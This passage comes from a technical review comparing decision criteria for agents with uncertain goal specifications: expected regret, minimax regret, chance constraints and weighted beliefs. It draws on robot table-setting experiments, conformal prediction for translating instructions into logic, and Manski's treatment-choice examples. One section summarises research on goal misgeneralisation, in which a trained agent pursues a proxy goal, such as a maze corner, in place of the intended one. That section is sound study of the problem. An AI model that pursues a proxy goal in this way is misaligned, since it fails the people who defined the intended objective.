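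The translator builds the formula one piece at a time. It prompts a language model several times for the next piece and uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence. These frequencies can be misleading, so the method corrects them with conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to set a cut-off. The set of answers above the cut-off contains the right one with the required probability.

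If the set has one answer, the translator adds it and moves on. If it has several, a second language model produces its own set, and the translator keeps only the answers in both. The user chooses if more than one answer is left, and the translation stops if none is correct.

Sundarsingh and colleagues report that their method reached success rates as high as 99% while asking for the user's help at a rate of 0.378%. In one comparison, adding the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%.

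The help is essential because a set that contains the right formula 95% of the time doesn't determine which formula the planner should execute. If the set has two members, the more likely one might be right only 60% of the time. The cut-off rule has the same weakness, since the total probability of the kept goals can be much higher than the chance that one run satisfies the true goal.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, control errors in the one formula that the planner will execute, instead of using sets. Their method works with any translator. It checks each finished formula and either accepts it or returns no formula. The user chooses a limit α on the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong.

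Two signals make up the suspicion score for each formula. For one, a language model translates the formula back into ordinary language, and another step compares the result with the instruction. The other measures how often repeated translations of the same instruction disagree in meaning. The method then tests possible cut-offs for the score on n examples with known answers. If a cut-off would accept k wrong formulas, it is allowed only if:

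(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 examples and α at 0.05, the cut-off can let through at most nine wrong formulas. With fewer than 19 examples, even a cut-off that lets through no wrong formulas fails the test, so the system declines every instruction.

Wang and colleagues report that their method stayed within the chosen error limit, α, for three formal languages, while methods that controlled only the coverage of a set did not. The limit applies to errors as a share of all instructions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than α. If the system accepts one instruction in five and α is 0.05, up to a quarter of the accepted formulas could be wrong.

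The guarantee would hold even if the suspicion score were useless. Suppose a translator is wrong 25% of the time. A system that accepted a random fifth of its formulas would accept a wrong one on 5% of all instructions, which is within the limit. With a perfect score, the system could accept 80% of the formulas and still accept a wrong one on only 5% of all instructions. A better score therefore makes the system more useful by letting it accept more formulas within the same limit.

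In the experiments, that quality varied a lot. The measure is the probability that a wrong formula gets a higher suspicion score than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Each signal alone scored about 0.87 for a specialised model translating into a language for spatial tasks, but only about 0.63 to 0.66 for a general model translating into signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and continuous measurements to LTL.

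Both guarantees assume that new instructions resemble the examples used for calibration, and both are averages over many instructions, so they do not give a probability for any one instruction. A system that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse on "reach B or reach C while avoiding A", which has two readings. To apply a chance constraint to that task, a planner still needs a probability for each reading.

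## How much freedom and how much risk each criterion leaves

Each candidate specification rules out some executions, so the more candidates an agent has to satisfy, the fewer executions it can choose from. In the overlapping example, if the agent never enters T0 and visits each W corner at most once, it has 16 possible executions, counting different orders separately and including the one in which it never leaves the start. Eleven of them include W0. If the agent must also visit W2, it has eight left, and if it must visit W1 too, it has six. Its guaranteed chance of satisfying the true specification is 0.4 when it must visit only W0, 0.75 when it must also visit W2, and 1 when it must visit all three.

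E(φ) is the set of executions that satisfy φ. An agent that has to satisfy both φ₁ and φ₂ must stay in the overlap of E(φ₁) and E(φ₂), which is never larger than either set. In the conflicting example, no execution lies in all three sets, so the agent has to give up at least one candidate.

A criterion's flexibility is the size of the set A of executions that it leaves open as equally good. If the agent chooses evenly from A and the true specification is φ, then:

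probability of violation = 1 − |A ∩ E(φ)| / |A|

The bars stand for the number of executions in a set. An added requirement can only shrink A or leave it unchanged, but it doesn't always reduce the risk. Suppose the robot follows a rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon, although the task doesn't require it. That rule halves the number of both valid and invalid orders, so the probability of violation stays the same. Shah, Kamath and colleagues call such rules "extra" because they restrict the robot without making it do anything wrong. A missing rule is more dangerous because it leaves the robot free to violate the specification.

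Freedom helps when something disrupts the usual order. According to MIT News' *Showing robots how to do your chores*, a robot that couldn't see the fork set the rest of the table and placed the fork once it came into view. A robot with the extra rule would have had to wait to place the spoon as well.

### Nested specifications

Shah, Li and Shah describe two cases in which the specifications are nested, so that any run satisfying a stricter one also satisfies the looser ones. The dinner table provides convenient numbers for both. A robot can put down eight objects in 40,320 different orders. Consider three specifications:

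- **Loose:** place all eight objects. All 40,320 orders qualify.
- **Middle:** also place the large plate before the small plate. This leaves 20,160 orders.
- **Strict:** also place the small plate before the bowl. This leaves 6,720 orders.

In the first case, the strictest specification is the most probable, with a probability of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the middle one and 0.1 for the loose one. The most-likely criterion, expected regret, minimax regret, maximum coverage and the cut-off rule (at any tolerance) all leave the robot the same 6,720 orders. If the loose specification is the true one, the robot has given up five-sixths of the orders it could have used.

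In the second case, the loosest specification is the most probable. With the probabilities reversed, the criteria no longer agree:

| Criterion | Orders left open | Lowest chance of satisfying the true specification | Average chance if the robot picks evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, minimax regret, maximum coverage, or cut-off with δ below 0.1 | 6,720 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cut-off with δ from 0.1 up to 0.4 | 20,160 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
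| Most likely, or cut-off with δ of 0.4 or more | 40,320 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The strict specification has a probability of only 0.1, yet because of it the expected-regret robot rules out two-thirds of the orders that the middle specification would allow. The robot would rule out just as many if the probability were 0.001, because any order outside the strict set would still have a slightly lower average. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* gives a smaller example, with a plate and a bowl, in which the same caution harms flexibility if the looser specification is true.

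None of these criteria rewards freedom for its own sake. The agent is free only where several runs tie for the best score. A designer who wants variety could use a true chance constraint instead and choose the most varied policy that succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

### The dinner-table experiment

Shah, Li and Shah measured freedom and risk on a robot arm that set a table with eight objects. The large plate, small plate and bowl form a stack, so the true specification requires the robot to place them in that order. The other five objects (a mug, a water glass and three pieces of cutlery) can go down at any point. This is the strict specification above, which allows 6,720 orders.

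The robot used the belief described earlier, with 25 formulas learned from 30 demonstrations and the true one ranked fourth. The formulas' average overlap with the true one, weighted by probability, was 85%, measured as the number of clauses found in both formulas divided by the number found in either.

The agents trained in simulation with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each state. During training, they took a random action 30% of the time to explore. At each step an agent chose which object to place next, and the placement succeeded 80% of the time. A failed placement should only have required another attempt, since an object that isn't on the table can't break an ordering rule.

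In the tests, the agents used a softmax policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the action's estimated value and T is the temperature setting. With T at 0.01, an agent chooses about equally among actions with almost the same value and very rarely takes one that is clearly worse. The different orders come from this random choice.

Shah, Li and Shah compared expected regret, the most-likely criterion, and the cut-off version of the chance constraint with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.3. For each of these four settings, they ran the robot 20 times and the simulation 20,000 times, and counted the distinct orders and the violations of the true specification.

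| Criterion | Formulas kept | Automaton states | Distinct orders, simulation | Violations, simulation | Violations, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 25 | 3,025 | 1,962 | 3 | 0 |
| Cut-off, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 4,253 | 5 | 0 |
| Cut-off, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 4,882 | 13 | 0 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,215 | 10,080 | 8 |

Each automaton state combines the records of progress on all the formulas. Shah, Li and Shah conclude that computation, creativity (their word for flexibility) and the risk of violation trade off against one another. They describe expected regret as the most risk-averse and least creative criterion.

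### How much of the variety was error

The most-likely policy used 10,215 distinct orders, by far the most of any policy. Only 6,720 orders are valid, so at least 3,495 of those it used violated the true specification. It failed in just over half of its simulated runs.

Shah, Li and Shah say that the most likely formula left out an ordering rule, but they don't say which one. Suppose it required the large plate to go down before both the small plate and the bowl, but allowed those two in either order. It would then permit 13,440 orders, half of them valid. A robot choosing evenly among them would fail half the time and use about 10,400 distinct orders in 20,000 runs, which is close to the actual figures of 50.4% and 10,215. Leaving out the rule about the two plates instead would give the same counts, so the data fit both formulas equally well.

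If this reconstruction is right, about half of the 10,215 orders were valid, or around 5,100, which is more than any other policy found. The most-likely criterion therefore probably gave the robot more useful freedom than the others but also made it fail about half the time. A count of distinct orders doesn't show either result if it mixes valid and invalid ones.

### Why expected regret left the least variety

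A robot that chose evenly among the valid orders would use about 6,380 of them in 20,000 runs, but the expected-regret policy used only 1,962. The most likely reason is that the policy had to follow extra rules, because it took account of all 25 formulas. Each extra rule about two otherwise unrestricted objects halves the number of acceptable orders, so one would leave 3,360 orders and a second, about a different pair, would leave 1,680.

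The temperature also affects the count. A run that violates a formula with probability p, and satisfies all the others, earns 2p less reward than a run that satisfies everything. If the agent's value estimates are exact and discounting makes no difference, a softmax agent facing a choice between the two takes the worse one exp(−2p/T) times as often. With T at 0.01:

- a formula with p = 0.05 is almost always decisive, because the agent takes the worse option about once for every 22,000 times it takes the better one
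- with p = 0.01, the ratio is about one to seven
- with p = 0.001, the agent takes the worse option about four times for every five times it takes the better one

The 21 least likely formulas had a total probability of at most 0.1, an average of less than 0.005 each. Many of them may have had only a weak effect on the agent's choices, unless several contained the same extra rule. A lower temperature, such as the 0.02 that Shah, Li and Shah used in the small grid examples, would have weakened these formulas further, and the expected-regret policy might then have used even fewer orders.

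Errors in the learned values can also reduce variety. If two orders are equally good but the agent's estimates for them differ by 0.02, it picks one about seven times as often as the other. This may partly explain why the policy with a tolerance of 0.3 used 4,882 orders rather than something closer to 6,380.

### Why the chance constraints caused so few violations

In simulation, the failure rate was 0.065% with a tolerance of 0.3 and 0.025% with a tolerance of 0.1. Both are far below the rate of up to 30% that a tolerance of 0.3 might suggest.

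With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent kept the four most likely formulas, including the true one, which would explain why violations were rare. Violations were also rare with a tolerance of 0.3, which is harder to explain because the agent kept only three formulas and dropped the true one.

This is probably because the three remaining formulas together supplied the missing rules. Ankit Shah, the first author, gave an example in AFCEA's *Robots Can Learn by Playing Copycat with Humans*. One formula puts the large plate before the small plate, a second puts the small plate before the bowl, and a third puts the large plate before the bowl. Each is incomplete, but a robot that satisfies all three follows the true order. If the second or third most likely formula in the experiment contained the rule missing from the first, dropping the true formula would have made almost no difference. This is an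 inference, since Shah, Li and Shah do not list the formulas.

The experiment could not test whether a tolerance of 0.3 leads to failure in at most 30% of cases. The tolerance concerns uncertainty about which specification is true, but all 20,000 runs used the same true specification. Under a different one, the same policy might have failed every time. Testing the tolerance would require many tasks, each with a new belief and a new true specification.

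### Computation, freedom and risk

For compatible formulas, the three-way trade-off between freedom, risk and computation is closer to a two-way one. When the agent drops formulas, it needs less computation and usually has more freedom, but it takes on more risk.

The saving depends on which formulas the agent drops. The 21 least likely ones accounted for at most 10% of the belief but about 85% of the automaton states. With the states of the table included, the planner had to handle 114,944 states for a tolerance of 0.1 and 90,368 for a tolerance of 0.3, compared with 774,400 for expected regret.

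On these figures, a tolerance of 0.1 looks like the best choice for this table. Compared with expected regret, it gave the robot more than twice as many orders and needed about a seventh of the states, with two more violations in 20,000 runs. Raising the tolerance to 0.3 added only 15% more orders. Going from three formulas to one removed fewer than half of the remaining states and raised the failure rate from almost zero to one half.

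MIT News reports the advice that designers should limit the chance of failure in safety-critical work and can allow more flexibility where failures do less harm. That seems right, but the dinner table example is only a weak test of it. A designer could have been confident that a tolerance of 0.3 was safe only by knowing that each of the top three formulas covered gaps in the others.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

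The comparison covers one task and one belief, and all the main differences depend on which formulas that belief contained. If the most likely formula had been the true one, the most-likely policy might have had the fewest states, many valid orders and no more violations than the other policies.

The robot runs add little to the simulation. A policy that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a violation. The runs also provide little evidence about variety. Under expected regret and under both tolerances, the robot used a different order in each of its 20 runs, but a policy choosing evenly among only 1,962 orders would do the same about nine times out of ten.

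The small differences in the simulation deserve caution too. Three violations against five could easily be chance. Three against 13 is harder to dismiss, since two policies with the same true failure rate would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. But Shah, Li and Shah give a single total for each criterion, so it's unclear how much the totals would change if the agents were trained again. MIT News reports six mistakes in 20,000 simulated runs, which matches none of the four totals. If that figure came from another training run, a difference of a few violations means very little.

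The comparison also had no minimax-regret policy, though for this belief the omission may not matter much. Shah, Li and Shah write that the expected-regret policy found executions that satisfied all 25 formulas. Such executions have no regret under any candidate, so expected regret and minimax regret would choose from the same set. Maximum coverage, which the comparison also left out, would choose from that set too. The three criteria would choose differently if the belief contained conflicting formulas.

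### Later evidence

No one seems to have published a repeat of this comparison. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks* (2021), Shah claims that policies made in this way are flexible and have a low error rate. The table supports both claims for expected regret and the two tolerances, but not for the most-likely criterion.

The user study in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* provides some further evidence about risk. Twenty-seven people each taught a robot to set a table with five objects, and the robot then planned by expected regret. It made no mistakes in three test runs per person, although the most likely formula differed from the true one for 11 of the 27. But those differences may have been harmless extra rules, and each person had already corrected the robot's belief by judging three of its attempts. The study did not compare criteria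 or count distinct orders.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) compares policies for the average reward function and for the single most likely one. In a game that involves releasing a ball, the policy for the most likely reward had a high average value under the belief but a very poor value at the 5th percentile. This fits the dinner-table result that planning for one candidate is risky, but it doesn't measure flexibility.

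Research on minimax regret has mostly kept the goal fixed. *To Explore or Not to Explore* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) plans a robot's route to satisfy a known LTL formula on a partly unknown map, and *Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (2026) does the same for teams of robots. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers agents that may learn a proxy for the intended goal, but the uncertainty is over which version of the environment the agent will face. None of these results shows how much freedom minimax regret would leave an agent that is uncertain about its goal.

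### What would settle the matter

The decisive test for the dinner table needs no robot or training. A program could list all 40,320 orders and check each one against the 25 formulas, which is about a million checks. It could then count how many orders each criterion rates as best and how many of those are valid. These counts would separate the freedom a criterion allows from the variety that a particular learning method and temperature produce. The program would also show whether the top three formulas together specify the true order.

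A general answer would require many tasks, including some where the candidates conflict. Each task would need a learned belief and an independently known true specification. Researchers could check whether a tolerance of 0.1 leads to failure in at most a tenth of the tasks, and whether the expected-regret criterion usually reduces freedom as much as it did here. They should train each agent several times, have it choose with equal probability among equally good actions, and report valid and invalid orders separately.

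Such a study should include minimax regret and allow randomised policies. The KAPS algorithm of Lutz and colleagues would be a poor fit because its policies always take the same action in the same state, although it solved the smaller disaster-rescue problem within a second. In the dinner-table task, such a policy would vary the order of placements only if a failed placement changed what it did next. The linear program for randomised policies is more suitable, but it returns only one of the possibly many policies with the lowest maximum regret. The researchers would have to add a rule for choosing the most varied of these policies, or the result would depend on which one the solver happened to return.

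## When the probabilities are wrong

Even after 30 demonstrations, the dinner-table robot gave the true formula only the fourth-highest probability. The most-likely criterion, expected regret and chance constraints all rely on probabilities like these. Minimax regret uses only the list of candidates, so errors in the probabilities don't affect it. But it also can't benefit from accurate probabilities, and a mistake in the list can do more damage.

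### When the belief gets the odds wrong

In the conflicting example, the belief gives the W2 goal a probability of 0.8. Let p be the actual share of similar tasks in which the W2 goal is true. An agent that minimises expected regret always visits W2, so it succeeds with probability p. The minimax-regret agent tosses a fair coin to choose between visiting W2 and visiting both W0 and W1, so it succeeds half the time whatever p is.

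| Real probability of the W2 goal | Success if the agent always visits W2 | Success with the coin toss | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Visiting W2 is better if p is above 0.5, and the coin toss is better if p is below it. The belief can therefore overstate the probability of the W2 goal by up to 0.3 before the coin toss does better. A chance constraint tolerates less error. With a tolerance of 0.2, visiting W2 only just qualifies. If p is really 0.75, the agent misses the required 80% success rate, even though visiting W2 is still its best option.

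A designer who doubts the belief can put a probability on that doubt. Suppose she gives the belief a 70% chance of being accurate and thinks there is a 30% chance that p is only 0.2. The overall probability of the W2 goal is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the agent should still visit W2. The coin toss becomes as good only when she gives the belief a 50% chance of being accurate. A supporter of minimax regret can answer that the designer may have no better source for the 30% than for the original 0.8.

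Expected regret limits the damage that wrong probabilities can do. Let d be the largest error in the probability that the belief assigns to any group of candidates. Satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, so this error changes a policy's average satisfaction by at most d. The chosen policy can appear up to d better than it is and a rival up to d worse, so the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most 2d. Similarly, a policy that meets a chance constraint under the belief actually succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ − d. The most-likely criterion has no such limit, because it can fall far short of the best policy even when the belief is correct.

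The limit helps only if d is small, and a designer may not know whether it is. Under the doubling rule described earlier, five demonstrations with the plates first raise the probability of the ordering rule from 0.5 to 0.97. If the teachers were acting out of habit, the demonstrations were no evidence either way and the probability should have stayed at 0.5. Then d is 0.47 and the limit is 0.94, which is almost no limit. The robot still succeeds in this case, because putting the plates first satisfies both candidates. Wrong probabilities lower its chance of success only when it has to give up one candidate to satisfy another.

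### When the list is wrong

If the true goal is missing from the list, no criterion protects the agent, because the calculation leaves that goal out. Under minimax regret, including an extra goal can also do harm.

In the overlapping example, a run that visits W0, W1 and W2 satisfies every candidate goal, so the minimax regret is 0. If we add the goal "never enter T0; never visit W0" with probability 0.001 and scale down the other probabilities to make room, an agent that minimises expected regret still visits all three places and succeeds with probability 0.999.

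The minimax-regret agent must now balance the goal that requires W0 against the one that forbids it. If it visits W0 with probability q, its regret is 1 − q under the first goal and q under the second, so it visits W0 on half its runs and its maximum regret rises to 0.5. If it always visits W1 and W2, its chance of satisfying the true goal is about 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80. The agent has given up a fifth of its chance of success because of a goal that is true one time in a thousand, and it would do the same if that goal were true one time in a million.

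Even the figure of 0.80 depends on breaking ties sensibly between policies with the same maximum regret. With a maximum regret of 0.5, the agent could also skip W1 and W2 on half its runs without raising that maximum, and its chance of success could then be as low as 0.5.

To leave such an unlikely goal off the list, the designer needs a rule for what to exclude, such as dropping every goal with a probability below 0.01. That rule relies on the probabilities that minimax regret was supposed to do without. It also makes the agent's behaviour change abruptly when a goal's probability crosses the cut-off. The expected-regret agent is much less sensitive here, since it stops visiting W0 only if the ban becomes more probable than the goal that requires the visit.

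### Judging an estimate by its worst case

Minimax regret can also be used to test other rules. A researcher can calculate the largest regret that could result from a rule that treats the best estimate as exact. Manski argues that this calculation should cover the state space, which is every state of the world the decision-maker considers possible. Researchers usually work with a smaller set, the model space, which contains only the states that fit their assumptions, so they can miss states outside it where a rule does badly.

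His example is the choice between confining and not confining young male offenders in Utah. Judges had confined 11% of them, and 23% of that group committed no new offence within two years. Among the 89% they did not confine, 41% committed none. If the state has to choose one sentence for everyone, an analyst who assumes that judges sentenced at random would compare 41% with 23% and recommend no confinement.

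However, judges may have confined the offenders who were most likely to reoffend anyway. The records don't show what would have happened to each offender under the other sentence, so Manski allows any outcome there. In the worst case for no confinement, confinement would have worked for all of the 89% who were not confined, and all of the 11% who were confined would have reoffended without it. Confinement would then have a success rate of 0.23 × 0.11 + 0.89 = 0.915, compared with 0.41 × 0.89 = 0.365 for no confinement, which gives a regret of 0.55. The same calculation for confinement gives a maximum regret of 0.45. The as-if rule therefore picks no confinement, the option with the larger maximum regret.

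That worst case is hard to believe, though, because it assumes that confinement would have worked for every offender who didn't receive it, when it failed for 77% of those who did. Elsewhere in the same work, Manski considers a milder assumption, that the unseen success rate for each treatment differs from the recorded rate by at most 0.5. Applied to the Utah figures, this assumption lowers the maximum regret of no confinement to 0.31 and that of confinement to 0.44. Minimax regret then selects no confinement, as the as-if rule does. The minimax-regret recommendation therefore depends on which states are included, much as an expected-regret recommendation depends on the probabilities.

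An estimate can also be badly wrong and still lead to good decisions. In *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, Manski (2021) considers a doctor who can either monitor a patient or treat aggressively. In one version, monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if ill, while treatment is always worth 0.5, so the doctor should treat if the probability of illness is above 0.5.

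Suppose the doctor has seen one earlier patient of the same kind, chosen at random, and assumes that this patient will turn out the same. The estimated probability of illness is then always 0 or 1, which is almost certainly false. Yet the maximum regret is only 1/16. It occurs, for example, when the real probability is 1/4, because the wrong choice is then worse by 0.25 and the doctor makes it a quarter of the time. Without any data, the maximum regret is 1/2 for a fixed choice and 1/4 for a coin toss. But when the stakes are uneven, with treatment worth less than about 0.17 or more than about 0.83, the doctor would have a lower maximum regret by ignoring the earlier patient.

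The as-if rule does well here because the one observation is drawn at random from the right population. The Utah records were not drawn this way, and neither were demonstrations from teachers who all share a habit.

Testing the belief on fresh demonstrations from those teachers would not reveal the problem, because a robot that expects plates first would pass perfectly. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, make the same objection to machine learning in general. Developers usually train a model on part of their data and check its predictions on the rest, but success on that check is weak evidence of how the model will perform in a population that differs from the one they sampled. Dominitz and Manski would instead evaluate a method over every population that might matter, and they favour minimax regret as the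 criterion. They concede that the computation is often demanding.

### Where as-if rules succeed and fail

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews the economic research on these questions since 2004. As-if rules come close to minimising the largest regret in common trial designs. When outcomes are yes-or-no and equal numbers of people receive each of two treatments, picking the treatment with more successes, and tossing a coin if they tie, minimises the largest regret exactly.

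The people in the study may differ from the people the policy will affect. In a result by Stoye that Opocher describes, the best rule under minimax regret then depends on how large that difference could be compared with the random error in the data. If the possible difference is small, the planner should follow the data. If it is larger, the planner should add random noise to the result before acting on it, and beyond a certain point should ignore the data and toss a coin. The planner therefore needs some idea of how large the difference could be, which the data can't provide.

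Some as-if rules are weakly dominated, meaning that another rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. One study in the review shows this for a government that divides a fixed budget among poor households and treats noisy estimates of each household's need as exact. In simulations, a rule that first pulls each estimate towards the pattern among all households produced sizeable gains.

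Minimax regret can also give odd advice. Suppose a treatment's effect can vary in any way with a patient's exact weight. No one in the trial will have exactly the same weight as the next patient to be treated, so the trial might reveal nothing about that patient. The minimax-regret rule is then to ignore the trial and toss a coin. Stoye's later work shows that the rule does use the data if the planner assumes a tight enough limit on how much the effect can differ between patients.

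Opocher notes that the worst cases in these proofs are often implausible in real settings, which researchers often mention as a weakness of the approach. One suggestion in the review is to recalculate the worst case after seeing the data, using only the states that are still possible. For the robot, this would mean removing specifications that the demonstrations contradict. The ordering rule and its looser alternative would remain, because both fit everything the teachers did.

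### Training against the worst case

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask whether training for low worst-case regret can prevent goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in levels (versions of the maze) where the cheese is somewhere else, called revealing levels here.

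Two theorems apply to training that gets close to its objective without reaching it. Let ε be the shortfall the training allows, on a scale where the best possible reward is at most 1.

- **Expected value:** if revealing levels make up a share of at most ε of the training levels, some policy counts as good enough in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment. Its loss after deployment is more than βC, where β is the share of revealing levels there and C is the least that a bad proxy-following policy loses in each of them.
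- **Minimax expected regret:** if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible for any mix of the same levels.

The first theorem holds because a policy can fail in every revealing level and still lose little on average in training. If 1% of training levels are revealing, such a policy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that allows a shortfall of 0.01 will accept it. If almost every level after deployment is revealing, the same policy fails almost everywhere. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since training might instead find a policy that goes to the cheese. An agent that maximised expected value exactly would also avoid the problem, as long as the revealing levels had some probability in training.

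The second theorem assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is also at most ε for any mix of levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three simple grid worlds. They varied the share of revealing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the agents only on revealing levels. The standard training method, domain randomisation, draws levels at random from a fixed mix.

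| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of revealing levels at which the standard method worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |

The regret-based methods use an adversary that searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and they train the agent on those levels more often. One method stores and replays such levels, and a more advanced one also edits them to make new ones. In the corner task, when 1% of levels were revealing, the standard method failed and every regret-based method worked. Some still worked when the share was lower.

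The methods also stopped working when revealing levels became rare enough, because the adversary can't replay a level it has never seen. The one exception was the editing method, which worked at every share of revealing levels above zero when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level. Normally the adversary has to estimate that score from the best result the agent has ever achieved on the level. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent rarely scored well in revealing levels by chance, so the estimates were unreliable and the editing method did worse than the standard method.

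These results support the idea that averaging can hide rare but important cases. They apply to uncertain goals only by analogy, because the designer knows the intended goal and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable in the revealing levels. The mouse can discover its mistake because it gets no reward for an empty corner, but the robot at the dinner table gets no such signal when it puts the fork down first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest future work on rewards that are uncertain in rare levels.

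The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't tell which case it is in. In the conflicting example, the agent doesn't know the true goal, so the lowest possible maximum regret is 0.5. A policy that comes close to this may still fail half the time. An adversary that looked for high regret would also keep choosing cases where the agent couldn't do any better, so the agent would get little practice in cases where it could improve.

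Maximin has a worse version of this problem, because its adversary can choose a maze with no route to the cheese, where the agent learns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximin training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal when some levels offer little reward to any policy.

### Weighting several beliefs

A designer doesn't have to choose between trusting one belief completely and ignoring probabilities altogether. Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, propose using several beliefs, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it. For candidate specifications, the rule is to choose the policy π that minimises:

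max over beliefs P of α(P) × Σ P(φ) regret(π, φ)

For each policy, the agent calculates its expected regret under each belief P and multiplies it by that belief's weight α(P). It then chooses the policy whose largest weighted regret is smallest. With only one belief, this is the same as minimising expected regret. If every belief has a weight of 1, the rule is minimax expected regret. If, in addition, there is one belief for each candidate, and it gives that candidate probability 1, the rule is ordinary minimax regret.

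In the conflicting example, suppose the designer gives a weight of 1 to the original belief, in which the W2 goal has a probability of 0.8, and adds a second belief in which that probability is 0.2. If the agent visits W2 with probability q, and otherwise visits W0 and W1, its expected regret is 0.8 − 0.6q under the first belief and 0.2 + 0.6q under the second. If the second belief also has a weight of 1, the agent visits W2 with probability 0.5. Reducing that weight to 0.5 raises the probability to about 0.78, and with a weight of 0.25 or less the agent always visits W2.

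The rule also deals better with the far-fetched goal in the overlapping example. If the ordinary belief has a weight of 1, and a second belief that assigns probability 1 to the ban on W0 has a weight of 0.01, the agent visits W0 on about 98% of its runs, compared with 50% under minimax regret.

Halpern and Leung update the weights by likelihood, so a belief loses weight if the evidence was less probable under it than under the others. Suppose both beliefs about W2 start with a weight of 1, and the designer learns that the W2 goal was true in a similar past task. This had a probability of 0.8 under the first belief and 0.2 under the second, so the second belief's weight falls to 0.25 and the agent always visits W2. If the goal had been false in that task, the agent would never visit W2. One observation is fairly weak evidence for such a large change, and a designer might soften it by including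 more moderate beliefs.

The designer still has to choose the beliefs and their starting weights, and she can get these wrong too. Opocher's review describes a different compromise, by Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, which uses probabilities for what the data can reveal and the worst case for what the data can't. At the dinner table, demonstrations show how often the teachers put the plates down first, but not whether they would object to another order. The robot would average over its uncertainty about how often they do this and assume they would object to another order, so it would put the plates down first.

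## Whether the choice survives added options, split hypotheses and changed scales

The policy chosen under a rule can also depend on how the designer sets up the problem. The choice may change when she adds a policy that the agent never uses, lists the same goal twice, or measures one goal's rewards in a different unit.

### Adding an option that the agent doesn't choose

Suppose there are two candidate goals, and the agent must pick one policy rather than randomize. At first it can choose only policy a or policy b. Then the designer adds policy c, which always fails goal 1 and always achieves goal 2.

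| Policy | Success under goal 1 | Success under goal 2 | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| b | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| c | 0 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |

Adding c changes the minimax regret choice from a to b, although c itself is not chosen. Policy c raises the best achievable value under goal 2 from 0.7 to 1.0, which adds 0.3 to the regret of both a and b under that goal. The choice changes because a already had its largest regret under goal 2, while b had none there.

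Randomising doesn't remove the effect. Without c, the best mixture uses b about 43% of the time. Adding c raises this to about 86%, even though the best mixture never uses c.

The other rules score each policy on its own values, so an unused option can't change their ranking of a and b. At even odds, a has an average success rate of 0.70 and b has 0.65. Adding c raises the expected regret of both by 0.15, so a still ranks above b. Maximin picks b with or without c.

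An unused option can also make the agent more reckless. Halpern and Leung describe a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Carrying on is worth 10,000 in the first case and −10,000 in the second, while going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 either way. Opening the box to check is worth 5,001 in the first case and −4,999 in the second.

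Under minimax regret, the robot checks the box, because checking has a maximum regret of only 4,999. If we add an option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on, the robot won't choose it, because that option has a maximum regret of 20,000. But adding it raises the maximum regret of checking to 14,999, while that of carrying on stays at 10,000, so the robot now carries on without looking in the box.

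### Chernoff's objection and the axioms

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this behaviour in 1954. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, quotes Chernoff's view that "the presence of an undesirable strategy" should not affect the choice among the other strategies. The objection rests on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an option the agent would reject from a small set should not become its choice when the set grows.

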